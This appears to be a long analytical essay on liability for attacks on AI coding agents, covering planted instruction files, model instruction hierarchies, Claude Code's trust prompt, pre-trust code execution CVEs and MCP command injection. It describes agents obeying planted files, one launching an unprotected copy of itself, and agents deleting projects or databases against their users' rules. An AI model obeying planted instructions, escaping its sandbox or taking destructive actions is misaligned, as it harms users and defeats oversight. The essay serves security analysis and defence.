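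Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had replied publicly by 2 November, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net. No reply seems to have followed. On 18 November OpenAI published an engineering article on the Codex sandbox. It describes training and alignment as the foundation of an agent's safety, and user-managed limits on file and network access as a further layer. By then, OpenAI had known for more than a year from NVIDIA's report that Codex would obey an instruction file no user had written.

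### Whose instructions the model follows

The model developer carries part of the responsibility if training largely determines whether the model goes along with a suspicious request, and the tests suggest that training makes a difference. According to Markovic, the researchers found that the model refused a short request to install the package, and that the real file's length and dull tone helped it get through. Claude Code often refused changes that looked wrong, and it normally asked a person to approve changes. The half of attempts that failed therefore probably includes some that the model stopped, for which Anthropic deserves credit as developer, and some that the approval request stopped, for which it deserves credit as vendor.

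Both companies publish rules on whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the central idea, a chain of command that gives each instruction a level of authority based on whether it came from OpenAI, the developer who built the application, or the user. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Under versions of the Spec from 2025, text in files, web pages and tool results had no authority unless a user or developer had delegated some to it.

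OpenAI replaced the Spec on 29 October 2026, a week after Forever's report. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The new version has an updated chain of command and, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice, so the rule about untrusted text has probably survived in some form.

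Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. The version published in January 2026 names Anthropic, operators and users as the three parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to. Operators are the businesses and individuals who build products on Claude. Claude should treat them roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer, following reasonable instructions without demanding reasons. Documents and search results are not among the three parties, so Claude should treat any instruction in them as information about the text and not as an order.

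Under either set of rules, a note from an unknown author in the Downloads folder should have no authority. The software around the model gives it authority. In early 2026, both Codex and Claude Code passed the text of instruction files to the model in a message marked as the user's. A model that received Forever's file this way would have received 13 kilobytes of engineering guidelines that appeared to come from its user. The tool's vendor decides how the text is labeled, and the published rules can't help much if that label is wrong.

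Even so, the model had some guidance to go on. A user who asks an agent to tidy a folder has not asked it to reconfigure the whole computer, and the chain of command also covers how agents should control side effects when their instructions leave gaps. Starting a second copy without protections is even harder to excuse, though accounts differ on how that happened. David writes that the file told Codex to do it, while KIberblick quotes Forever's description of the switch as "a flag the model wrote itself". Both may be true, but the more the model improvised, the more of the blame belongs to its developer.

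OpenAI has limited how far anyone can hold it to these rules by saying that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", a caveat reported in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The Spec is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI thinks a model should do, but it only weakly supports a claim that OpenAI promised anyone a model that does it.

Training models to distrust every instruction that the user did not write would also cause problems. Churchill (2026), in *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys*, describes two Linux projects whose maintainers use AGENTS.md to catch contributions that no person has read. NetworkManager's file requires agents to include a rare word in any message they write to the project. The systemd file requires them to add a note to the project's introductory document that a human must delete before submitting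 the change. A contributor who skips the reading would prefer that the agent ignore both rules, but the maintainers own the project and are entitled to set terms for contributions, even though they are neither operator nor user. A model given only the text has to guess whether it came from someone with that right or from an attacker.

The vendor can give the model some of the information it lacks, such as marks showing whether the file belongs to the project's recorded history, whether it came from the web and whether the user has ever approved it. The developer can then train the model to take those marks into account. OpenAI is both vendor and developer for Codex, as Anthropic is for Claude Code, so neither can blame another company when its agent obeys a planted file. Cursor runs models from several developers, so a user with the same complaint could pursue two companies, and each could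 say that the other should have caught the file.

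## Claude Code's trust prompt and what a yes consents to

A hostile settings file can cause harm without the model obeying any instructions, so the dispute over responsibility is mainly between the tool vendor and the user. Anthropic treats it as a defect in Claude Code if a project's settings make something run before the user accepts the trust prompt, but considers the user to have consented to anything the settings run afterwards.

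### How Anthropic drew the line

The rule developed through a series of bug reports, several of them from the security company Check Point. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe telling Anthropic in July 2025 that a project's settings could make Claude Code run commands at the start of a session. In their test, they accepted the trust prompt. Because it said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", they expected to be asked again before the command ran, but it ran without a second prompt.

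Anthropic fixed this by rewriting the prompt. The company wrote in its advisory, which GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) reproduces, that the old warning had not properly explained that a yes would let files run without additional confirmation, and that this "may not have been clear to a user". Anthropic treated the unclear prompt as a vulnerability even though the commands had run after the user said yes.

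Three more flaws involving project settings each received a CVE. CVE-2025-59536 let a project approve its own helper programs, which then started before the user had answered the trust prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) attributes this to a bug in the prompt, and Anthropic fixed it in 19 days. CVE-2026-21852 let a project redirect Claude Code's traffic, including the user's access key, to an attacker's server before the user had answered. That fix took two months. CVE-2026-33068 let a project suppress the prompt entirely. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) explains that Claude Code read the project's settings before determining whether to show it.

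Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published on 7 May 2026, examined what these repairs had left in place. A project could still include one file that defined a helper program and another that approved it in advance. When the user pressed Enter at the trust prompt, Claude Code started the program before the model had done anything. The program could read any file the user could, including passwords and other projects.

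Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks it undertakes to prevent. It said that users who accept the prompt consent to the project's full configuration. It also said that CVE-2025-59536 had been a defect because code ran before the prompt, but that the boundary is working as designed when code runs after it. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* quotes much the same answer to a separate report. Anthropic wrote that Claude Code "places the security boundary at the trust decision".

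### The case for the rule

It is easier to check whether code ran before or after a keypress than to agree on which settings are too dangerous for a project file. Shared settings also give a new colleague the team's helper programs without manual installation. And a programmer who trusts a project will often run its installer or tests within minutes, so a hostile project hardly needs a settings file to run harmful code. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) advises developers to treat trusting a project as "like running its setup script". Even Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may put the boundary where it likes.

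The point about installers is weaker when somebody opens a project to find out whether it is safe. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* calls looking through unfamiliar code before running it an old and reasonable habit. Suppose Ines, the programmer at the ferry-booking firm, wants Claude Code to check a supplier's project for anything suspicious. She must accept the trust prompt first, and by the time the agent reads its first file, the project's helper program may already be running.

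A vendor's security boundary determines which bugs it will fix. The claim that a user consented needs more support, because it concerns what that person knew and chose. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), an influential summary of American case law, accepting a risk excuses whoever created it only if the person who accepted it knew of the risk, understood it and acted voluntarily. Acceptance is not voluntary if the defendant's wrongdoing left the person no reasonable alternative. Anthropic was answering a bug report, not a lawsuit, but its argument similarly requires that the prompt told users what a yes allows, and that users understood the scope of that permission, had an alternative and chose freely.

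### What the prompt tells the user

In May 2026 the prompt read, "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" It also said Claude Code would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". The word "execute" is Anthropic's best evidence that it told users the truth. But the prompt did not mention helper programs or list the ones about to start, and a reader could easily take "execute" to mean that the agent might run files later, during a task.

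An earlier version of the prompt was clearer. According to Adversa AI, before version 2.1 it warned that a project's helper programs could run code and offered to trust the folder with those programs disabled. Donenfeld and Vanunu saw a warning of this kind in 2025, after their first report, and thought it would make users much harder to trick. So Anthropic fixed a vulnerability by adding a specific warning, then later replaced that warning with a general one.

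In its 2025 advisory, Anthropic faulted the original prompt for not explaining that files could run without further confirmation, and the 2026 wording that Adversa AI quotes does not explain it either. By that standard, the claim that users were told is doubtful. More people may read a shorter prompt, which would be a fair reason for the change.

### How far a yes reaches

The word "here" suggests that the permission stops at the folder, but a helper program can reach everything on the machine that the user can. Adversa AI argues that a reasonable person who trusts a folder means to trust the code inside it, not to give that code access to everything outside. An experienced programmer might answer that programs normally have this access. Installing an ordinary package also runs a stranger's code with the same reach, and people who have done that for years probably understand the risk quite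 well. Anthropic's argument is fairly strong against such users, but much weaker against someone who has just started building software by describing it to an agent.

Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, approving a folder also approves later changes to it, and that the vendors confirm this is intended. If Ines trusts the ferry firm's project in March and her colleague Tom accepts a new file from an outsider in June, her agent can start a new program the next morning without asking her. Under Anthropic's rule, she consented to that file in March, before it existed.

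People who turn on automatic updates also agree to unknown future code, but that code comes from one publisher they chose. Changes to a shared project can come from anyone whose contribution gets past a reviewer.

OpenAI has narrowed this kind of consent for some settings. Datadog Security Labs found that Codex makes users review each command that a project sets to run automatically at certain points, and requires another review if the command's definition changes. Claude Code has no such second review. Codex's review does not cover changes to a script that an approved command calls, and Datadog's researchers got around it by defining a helper program, which Codex started as soon as they trusted the project. Datadog sells a product that watches for this behaviour.

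Accounts of the fix for CVE-2026-21852 describe different changes, and the difference affects what a yes consents to. Donenfeld and Vanunu write that Claude Code now sends nothing until the user accepts the prompt, while Adversa AI says that project files can no longer change the destination at all. If Anthropic had only added the delay, then by its own rule a yes would include consent to sending one's access key to a stranger, which hardly anyone would knowingly agree to.

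### Whether the user had an alternative

Claude Code's old prompt let a user work in a folder without starting the folder's helper programs. After Anthropic removed that option, anyone who wanted to do this had to find another way.

A user can also read the settings files first, or open the project on a disposable machine that holds no passwords. A firm can install central settings that no project can override and use them to block helper programs it has not approved. These precautions work, but people have to know about them. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that his company had not often seen such central settings in secure use. He has a product to sell and gave no count, but it is plausible that few individual programmers write company-style policies for their own laptops.

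Reading the files first is also less reliable than it seems, because an attack can succeed if the reviewer misses a single setting that lets the project run its own code. Datadog's researchers made Claude Code run a project's own program through a setting that only changed where the computer looks for ordinary commands.

This may be Anthropic's easiest premise legally, because nobody has to use Claude Code. But Anthropic could change the design to offer a middle option again. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced software, then only a research preview, that can sandbox helper programs as well as agents. A prompt could therefore offer to trust a project but confine its programs to the folder.

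### A preselected yes

The prompt opens with "Yes, I trust this folder" already highlighted, so a user who presses Enter out of habit accepts. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent to cookies. Anthropic has a better case than the cookie company because its users must at least press Enter, but pressing Enter doesn't show that they read the question.

Adversa AI says, without giving data, that developers click through such prompts dozens of times a week. Penligent, another security vendor, cites Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of permission prompts. That figure covers requests during a session, not the trust prompt. It shows that users routinely approve requests, but not that they do so carelessly, since most of the requests may well have deserved approval.

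SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis* compares the trust prompt to Chrome's security warnings, which it says almost everyone clicks through. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013), which studied more than 25 million browser warnings, found more mixed results. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates but only a third of Firefox's, and no more than about a quarter of either browser's warnings about malware and phishing. Differences between the browsers' users may explain some of the gap between Chrome and Firefox, but the study suggests that people heed well-designed warnings.

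Anthropic had already designed a separate, stronger warning for projects whose settings would switch on the mode that skips permission questions. Claude Code showed it in red, with "No, exit" preselected. Adversa AI asked why helper programs did not get the same warning, since they start without the model, which gets no chance to refuse. Anthropic answered that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that an additional layer of defence on one did not mean the other lacked a boundary.

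This reply may explain how the design came about, but it does not address what a user would think. Someone who sees a red warning for one danger will reasonably assume that a bland question involves a smaller danger. Anthropic has since stopped project files from switching on that mode, so it evidently does not think a general yes should cover everything a project's author might put in a settings file.

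### How four tools ask

Adversa AI repeated its test on three other command-line tools. All four tools started the project's helper programs once the user accepted the prompt, but their prompts described the decision differently. The table shows the prompts as they were in May 2026.

| Tool | Does the prompt mention helper programs? | Does it list them? | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | No | No | Yes, I trust this folder |
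| Gemini CLI (Google) | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI (Cursor) | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI (GitHub) | No | No | Yes |

Google's prompt best supports a claim of consent, because a user can see that something is about to start. But the attacker chooses the program's name, and Adversa AI points out that a hostile program can be called "linter", after a common kind of tool that checks code for mistakes. An expert would learn more from a prompt that displayed the actual command, but a beginner would learn very little from it.

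Google already lists the programs, so Anthropic and GitHub could presumably do so at little expense. Otherwise, each user has to find and interpret the files alone. For this information, the vendor is therefore the cheapest cost avoider.

Adversa AI also wants vendors to ignore any approval of helper programs that comes from inside the project, and to require a separate yes for each new program. Those changes would burden users more, because each new colleague on a team that relies on ten shared programs would have to answer ten questions.

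Cursor's desktop editor, unlike its command-line tool, leaves the trust prompt off by default. In September 2025 the company Oasis Security showed that a project could therefore run a command as soon as a user opened it. Cursor cannot claim that users who kept this default consented at a prompt, only that they could have turned the prompt on, which assumes they knew it existed.

### Build systems, where no prompt appears

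Many teams use automated build systems, servers that assemble and test every proposed change. Some also run Claude Code there, for example to review the change. No one is at a terminal, so the trust prompt never appears. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic's official add-on for GitHub also approves a project's helper programs automatically, so a proposed change can get one approved just by including the file that defines it.

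Suppose an outsider sends the ferry firm a small fix with such a file in it. If the firm's build system runs Claude Code on every proposed change, the outsider's program may start before Tom has opened this one. It can then read any passwords on the build server. In Adversa AI's demonstration, on a project it owned, a planted secret reached an outside address seconds after the process began.

Anthropic's rule depends on somebody saying yes, but nobody is asked when Claude Code runs in an automated build. Anthropic could reply that the person who set up the build system consented for the team. That person decided which changes Claude Code would run on and which passwords it could reach, and could have limited it to changes a colleague had already reviewed. By default, GitHub also withholds a project's stored secrets from automated runs triggered by an outsider's copy of the project, so the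 worst leaks require either a riskier setup or an attacker who already has write access.

This is a reasonable argument for holding the deployer partly responsible, but it relies on a very broad idea of consent. The person who set up the system agreed to have an AI model read proposed changes. They were not asked on screen whether strangers could start programs on the server, and they never saw those programs. A vendor could require whoever sets up the system to name each permitted helper program. That person already has to write a configuration file for the system, so the extra work would be small.

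eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that after researchers showed how to steal passwords through Gemini CLI in a build system, Google rated the problem 10 out of 10 for severity. Google then changed how the tool decides what to trust when no user is present, even though the change could break existing setups. The same research project included an attack that reached Claude Code through a GitHub issue (a post reporting a bug or requesting a change), and Anthropic assigned it a CVE. Anthropic therefore accepts that it has duties in build systems, at least when an attacker gets in by manipulating the model.

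### What users approve during the work

After the trust prompt, an agent may ask for permission many more times. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents destroying, altering or leaking files, or being open to such misuse. Of these, 207 involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, and the other 83 described weaknesses. Among those of the 207 that gave enough detail, 42% involved harm outside the project folder and 40% involved irreversible damage.

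The researchers then looked for causes in all 290 reports and often found more than one per report. Failures in the tool contributed to 218, the model's mistakes to 168 and the user's review to 105. In 80 of those 105 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user approved a request that did not show what would happen. For example, a request to run a project's setup program looks routine but does not show what the program contains.

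The 80 users who had switched off the questions made a more deliberate choice than someone who presses Enter at a trust prompt, so a vendor can argue more convincingly that they consented. But they often switched the questions off to escape hundreds of interruptions per session. One Cursor user disabled deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had accepted some risk, but surely had not agreed to risk losing that much.

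These counts cannot establish who was at fault. About 70% of the reports came from GitHub's issue trackers, where people usually report problems with software rather than their own mistakes. The researchers also excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action, and they counted a safeguard's failure to stop a model's mistake as a tool-side cause. They labelled 100 reports by hand, and an agent labelled the full set under their review. They also presented their own file system as a remedy. Even allowing for these limitations, user review played a part in only 36% of the reports, so a theory that rests mainly on the user's approval does not explain most of them.

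### When code runs before the prompt

If vendors treat anything that runs before the user says yes as a defect, they should accept such reports quickly and publish them. Manifold Security, which also sells agent security, in effect tested this on 1 September 2026 by disclosing eight flaws in seven coding agents. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) describes the shared cause. When an agent starts, it uses Git, the program that records a project's history, to check which files have changed. The project's own Git settings can name a command for Git to run during that check. In Claude Code and an agent called Hermes, the command ran before the user had accepted the trust prompt.

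The attack works only if the project folder arrives whole, for instance in an archive or on a shared drive. Cloning a project, the usual way to download one, does not copy those Git settings.

Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* had already described ways to run code in Claude Code before the trust prompt appeared, and in November 2025 Anthropic released a version that no longer ran the Git check that early. Manifold found the check running early again in a version from June 2026. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) points out that Microsoft had closed the same kind of hole in its editor Visual Studio Code in 2021, so the danger was well known.

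Anthropic followed its rule unevenly. grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* describes the vendors' responses. Manifold reported the startup flaw on 26 June. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of another from that day and patched the flaw about three days later. On 15 July, Manifold reported a second route, through a review command. Anthropic matched it to an internal ticket, but the route still worked on 1 September. Closing a report as a duplicate is good evidence that the vendor knew of the flaw, but it doesn't protect users until the flaw is fixed. By 9 September, newer versions of Claude Code contained code to switch off the dangerous Git feature, according to grith, which sells a competing form of protection.

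On the day of Manifold's disclosure, OpenAI published three CVEs for the same kind of flaw in Codex, crediting three other research groups. It stressed that the command ran outside the sandbox and without the user's approval. The victim still had to open a hostile folder, as with the Codex flaw described in Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), which OpenAI also patched. OpenAI did not treat opening the folder as consent to whatever followed.

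Other vendors were slower, and Qwen Code, Grok Build and Hermes all remained vulnerable on 1 September. Qwen Code's developers had accepted Manifold's report, Grok Build's had closed it as a duplicate, and Hermes's had not assessed it.

Cursor is the clearest exception to the rule. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* covers a separate flaw that Manifold reported on 20 July 2026. When a user asked Cursor's command-line agent to work in a fresh copy of a project, the agent ran a command from the project's files before asking about trust. An ordinary clone of the project was enough to deliver the command. Within three days, Cursor changed the agent to ask before running the command, as the rule would require. It then closed the report as merely informative and published no advisory.

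One of Cursor's reasons was that the user has to clone or open an attacker's project. The same was true of a similar flaw from 2025, which has a CVE with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. If opening a project were enough to excuse the vendor, the trust prompt would have no purpose. Without an advisory, people still using the old version were also less likely to learn that they needed to update.

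Cursor's fix also left a gap that consent cannot cover. According to Manifold, once the user accepts the prompt, the project's command still runs outside the sandbox, even if the user has explicitly turned the sandbox on. Cursor therefore acts on the user's acceptance of the project but not on the instruction to confine it.

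## The Model Context Protocol and the duty to check commands

Many of the helper programs behind the trust-prompt disputes connect to the agent through MCP, the standard that Anthropic created in late 2024. In MCP, the agent tool is called a client and the helper program a server, even when both run on the same laptop. To use a local server, the client reads a command from a settings file, starts the program the command names and exchanges messages with it. The Model Context Protocol specification calls this local channel stdio.

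Most developers don't write that part themselves. They use a software development kit, ready-made code that the MCP project publishes in ten programming languages. The kit starts whatever program the command names. If the program isn't an MCP server, the kit reports an error, but the program has already run.

Responsibility for a bad command runs along a chain. The standard's designers decided that clients may start local programs, the kit's makers wrote the code that starts them, tool vendors decided who may supply a command, and a user or a stranger supplied it. In April 2026 the security company OX Security argued that those at the top of the chain should restrict these commands. Anthropic and several other companies declined.

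### Commands from strangers

OX's research began in November 2025 with GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the team found the weakness in a feature that lets users add their own MCP server. The team then looked for it elsewhere, and OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports more than 30 private disclosures, more than ten CVEs and six live services on which the researchers ran commands. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* now lists twelve CVEs from this research, all for products built with the kits and none for the kits or the standard.

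Most of these products have a web page where people can add MCP servers, so the machine's owner may not know the person who supplies the command. Suppose the ferry firm offers travel agencies an online assistant, and Tom adds a form where each agency can connect its own booking tool. If he passes what they enter to the kit without checking it, any agency can start any program on the ferry firm's server. Ines gains no new power when she puts the same command in a settings file on her own laptop, because she could already run it herself.

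MCP's designers expected it to run on personal computers. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the standard, describes the original setting as one application communicating with a local program. The risk grew when developers moved the same code onto shared servers.

OX also tested coding tools. In the editor Windsurf, hostile web content could make the agent add a server to its own settings file, and the server's command then ran without further action by the user. Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot all required at least one approval before such an edit, and OX says their makers therefore did not count the problem as a vulnerability. Only Windsurf received a CVE. OX then submitted a test server with a harmless payload to eleven online directories of MCP servers, and nine accepted it.

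OX sells code security, and it announced new detection features for its customers along with the findings.

### How many installations were exposed

OX reported 7,000 public servers, up to 200,000 vulnerable installations and 150 million downloads. The server count is the best supported of these figures. flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report* puts it at exactly 7,374, based on a search with Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. Shodan can show what software a machine appears to run, but not whether an attack would succeed, since the owner may have added a password or a sandbox.

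OX extrapolated its estimate of 200,000 installations from the 7,000 found, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. That means about 27 undetected installations for each one found. Many programs run on private networks where Shodan cannot detect them, but outsiders cannot easily reach them either.

Other scans don't settle the number. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) reports 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April, four days after the company began looking, and over 21,000 by 6 May. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the security company Bitsight had counted only about 1,000 with no access controls. These scans counted MCP services that answer over the internet, which don't necessarily let visitors choose a program to start.

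The download figure is a very poor measure of exposure. It appears to be the sum of 73 million downloads of Anthropic's Python kit, 57 million of LiteLLM and 22 million of FastMCP. LiteLLM and FastMCP both build on the kit, so one installation can count twice. Automated build systems also download the same package every time they run. By July 2026, downloads of the kits had passed 400 million a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), which is plainly not a count of people or machines. Most developers who download a kit presumably write the command themselves and never let a stranger influence it.

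A study of a different weakness shows how misleading a raw count can be. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* describes using AI to search more than 19,000 MCP server projects for flaws. Only 4.1% of the flaws the AI flagged were exploitable, and the company estimated that between 3.1% and 8.6% of the projects contained one.

### What Anthropic said

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. OX's report quotes only one word of the reply, in which Anthropic called the behaviour "expected". OX adds, in its own words, that Anthropic considers the design a secure default and input checking the developer's responsibility. VentureBeat noted that this fuller version comes from OX. Anthropic did not answer VentureBeat's request for comment.

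flyingpenguin, whose author promotes a rival tool of his own, prints a longer reply in which Anthropic says, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". If the quotation is accurate, it confirms half of OX's account, but it doesn't mention developers. LangChain, which makes a popular library for building agents, was explicit. It called it "the responsibility of the application author to validate and sanitize inputs".

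Anthropic may have been comparing stdio with a network connection. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends stdio for local servers because it limits access to the client that started the program, while a network connection might be open to other programs on the machine. In that sense the default is secure, but it does not limit which program starts or what that program can reach.

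According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic revised its security policy after OX's first report to advise caution with stdio. The Model Context Protocol maintainers go further in the project's July 2026 policy, writing that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that stdio "is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants to run servers with fewer privileges must enforce that limit themselves. This is close to OpenAI's answer to NVIDIA about the hostile package. It is sound about what a program can do once it has started, but OX's complaint was about who gets to choose the program.

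### Whether starting a program is a flaw

A developer of an agent tool gave a good defence of Anthropic in the reader comments under Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. He argued that stdio exists to start programs, so a kit that starts them is working as intended. He added that if Anthropic restricted the command, an attacker who publishes a hostile server could move the harmful code into the server itself. The developer would hold the directories that distribute such servers responsible.

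This argument holds for hostile servers, because checking the command that starts one cannot make its code safe, just as with a hostile package. It is much weaker for Tom's web form, where the attacker controls only the command. If the ferry firm limited agencies to a short list of its own programs, the attacker would have nowhere else to put the harmful code.

Even for the web form, the product is arguably to blame. Every major programming language has a function that starts other programs. When a developer passes a stranger's text to that function, the CVE normally goes to the developer's product, because only the developer knows where the text came from. The MCP project's own debugging tool, MCP Inspector, fits this practice. It received a CVE in 2025 because outsiders could make it start programs, and the maintainers fixed the flaw by requiring authentication.

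OX Security's best reply is that developers may not realise what they are calling. A programmer who uses a language's own function for starting programs knows what it does, but one who adds an MCP server may think they are setting up a connection. OX complains that the kits gave developers no warning. The kits do ask for a command to run, though, so a careful developer had a fair chance to notice.

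The makers of Flowise, a tool for building agents, tried to check commands by allowing only certain programs and removing special characters. OX still got past both checks in one step by having a permitted program start a different one. flyingpenguin concludes that the design left a developer vulnerable even after doing what Anthropic asks, and that this greatly weakens the defence that developers are responsible. I would conclude only that Flowise checked the program's name but not everything the program could do, and that a development kit with the same kind of list would have had the same vulnerability.

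### The four changes OX wanted

OX proposed four changes, and Anthropic declined all of them, according to flyingpenguin.

- Clients would start only programs declared in advance in a manifest, a fixed list that ordinary input cannot alter.
- The kits would block high-risk programs by default.
- A developer who wants to build commands from changeable input would have to switch on a mode labelled dangerous.
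- Directories of MCP servers would require a security manifest signed by a verified developer.

The manifest would protect web products most, provided the operator writes it. It would do little to protect a project folder, because anyone who can plant a settings file there can probably plant a manifest too. Blocking high-risk programs has the same problem that Flowise had, because many ordinary programs can start others. Signatures would help investigators trace a hostile server's publisher, but a signed program can still be harmful, and a kit cannot make a directory check signatures.

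The dangerous mode is meant to make developers stop and think before switching it on, though it wouldn't stop an attacker afterwards. PyYAML, a widely used Python library for reading settings files, made a similar change. It had a loading function that could run code hidden in a file, and its maintainers warned about this in the documentation for years. In 2019 they began warning developers who had not chosen a loading method, and in 2021 they made the choice compulsory, which broke some existing programs. Anthropic could have done something similar without changing what MCP is for.

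### One repair upstream or hundreds downstream

OX argues that a single change in the kits would protect every product built on them. Otherwise, the more than 200 affected open-source projects it counted would need separate repairs. When OX published, only three of the ten products in its original list had a fix, and one had added a warning. OX reported LangFlow's problem on 11 January 2026, and the maintainers did not acknowledge it directly until 18 March. Small projects also repeat each other's work. llmist's *MCP Security*, for example, describes a list of permitted commands that one such project built for itself.

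But changing the kits also makes work for developers who were never at risk. In an invented example, 200 products let strangers choose commands, and each has an expected loss of $10,000 a year. A developer can fix one product for $2,000. Changing all the kits costs $100,000, and the developers of 10,000 projects must then spend half an hour adapting each one, at $50 per project. The developers of 40 of the 200 risky products switch the new protection off.

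| First year | Cost of prevention | Losses that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | $0 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| All 200 developers fix their products | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Three in ten developers do | $120,000 | $1,400,000 | $1,520,000 |
| The kits change | $600,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |

If developers reliably checked commands, Anthropic would be right to leave the checking to them. At the repair rate in OX's list, the kit makers are the cheapest cost avoider, but only if the average project can adapt to their change in about an hour. A change that took each project two hours would cost more than it saved in the first year. The savings might still exceed the cost later, because new products would start out protected and old ones would need no further work. The case for having the kit makers act is therefore good for a small change, such as a warning or a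 dangerous mode, but doubtful for a redesign.

Neither approach removes the deployer's share of the responsibility. LangFlow's makers designed it to run on a user's own machine, yet OX found 915 copies open to the internet. Whoever put them there could easily have kept them private.

### Who answers for a donated standard

Anthropic no longer owned MCP when OX approached it, having given the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, the move would ensure vendor-neutral governance. Tom's Hardware reported in April that Anthropic was still responsible for maintaining the software development kits. Other companies help maintain several of them, including Microsoft with the C# kit and Google with the Go kit. Anthropic therefore could not argue that the code was no longer its responsibility, although it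 now needed others' agreement to change the standard itself.

American courts have occasionally held standards bodies responsible for harm. In 1996 the Supreme Court of New Jersey found the American Association of Blood Banks liable to a man infected with HIV by a transfusion, because it had not recommended a screening test. The association inspected and accredited blood banks, which largely followed its standards. Other courts have declined to hold standards bodies responsible when those bodies had no power to enforce their advice.

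The MCP project is somewhere in between. It cannot make Cursor or Windsurf display a particular warning, but it writes the kits that run in their products. It also encouraged the use of stdio in its November 2025 specification, under which clients "SHOULD support stdio whenever possible". In standards, "should" means that a developer needs a good reason not to comply. People who recommend a feature this strongly ought to make its dangers hard to miss.

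The maintainers had seen part of the problem before OX did. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, warned that client makers "may unknowingly create vulnerable installation flows". His proposal, which the project adopted, requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the exact command in full, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for the user's approval. Delimarsky acknowledged that users might approve a hostile command anyway and that vendors might implement the check badly.

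The rule puts the duty on tool vendors but leaves two large gaps. First, it doesn't clearly cover a settings file that arrives inside a shared project. None of the four trust prompts in Adversa AI's *TrustFall* displayed the command, including the one in Anthropic's own Claude Code. Second, approval is useless in a web form like Tom's, because the person who clicks "yes" is the attacker. The protocol's current guidance also recommends, but does not require, that clients run local servers in a sandbox, which would help in both situations.

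The standard's next version, released on 28 July 2026, did not change any of this. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists many revisions, including stricter rules for logins, but no limit on which local programs a client may start. Akamai, a security vendor, said before the release that the new version removed several old risks but left developers to build critical security boundaries themselves. In August, Soria Parra's *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026) announced five priorities for the following months. According to API Evangelist's *The MCP Roadmap Is An API Roadmap* (2026), they include agent identity, security for large organisations and better kits for developers. Checking commands is not a separate priority, though it may fit under one of the five.

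The Model Context Protocol's maintainers have at least assigned the subject to a Security Interest Group, whose remit includes how clients can verify the programs they start, how to isolate those programs and which security defaults the kits should share. The group vets proposals and passes them to the people who can act on them. By late November it had not announced a rule on commands. The project's security policy also commits kit maintainers to check whether a flaw in one kit affects the others so that they can release repairs together, which is the sort of coordination OX's proposals would need.

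If the maintainers decided to withdraw free-form commands from the standard, a policy adopted with the July version would require them to keep the feature for at least twelve months after marking it for removal. The policy applies to the specification, so the kits' makers could add a warning much sooner.

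## Harm from files the user wrote

In most disputes so far, an attacker planted a file or a command, and the other parties argued over who should have stopped it. Two cases from 2026 had no attacker. In February, an agent with a combative personality file published a piece attacking a stranger. In April, another agent deleted a company's database despite written rules against destructive commands. The first agent's operator played down the file's importance, while the company's founder thought his rules should have mattered much more.

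### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

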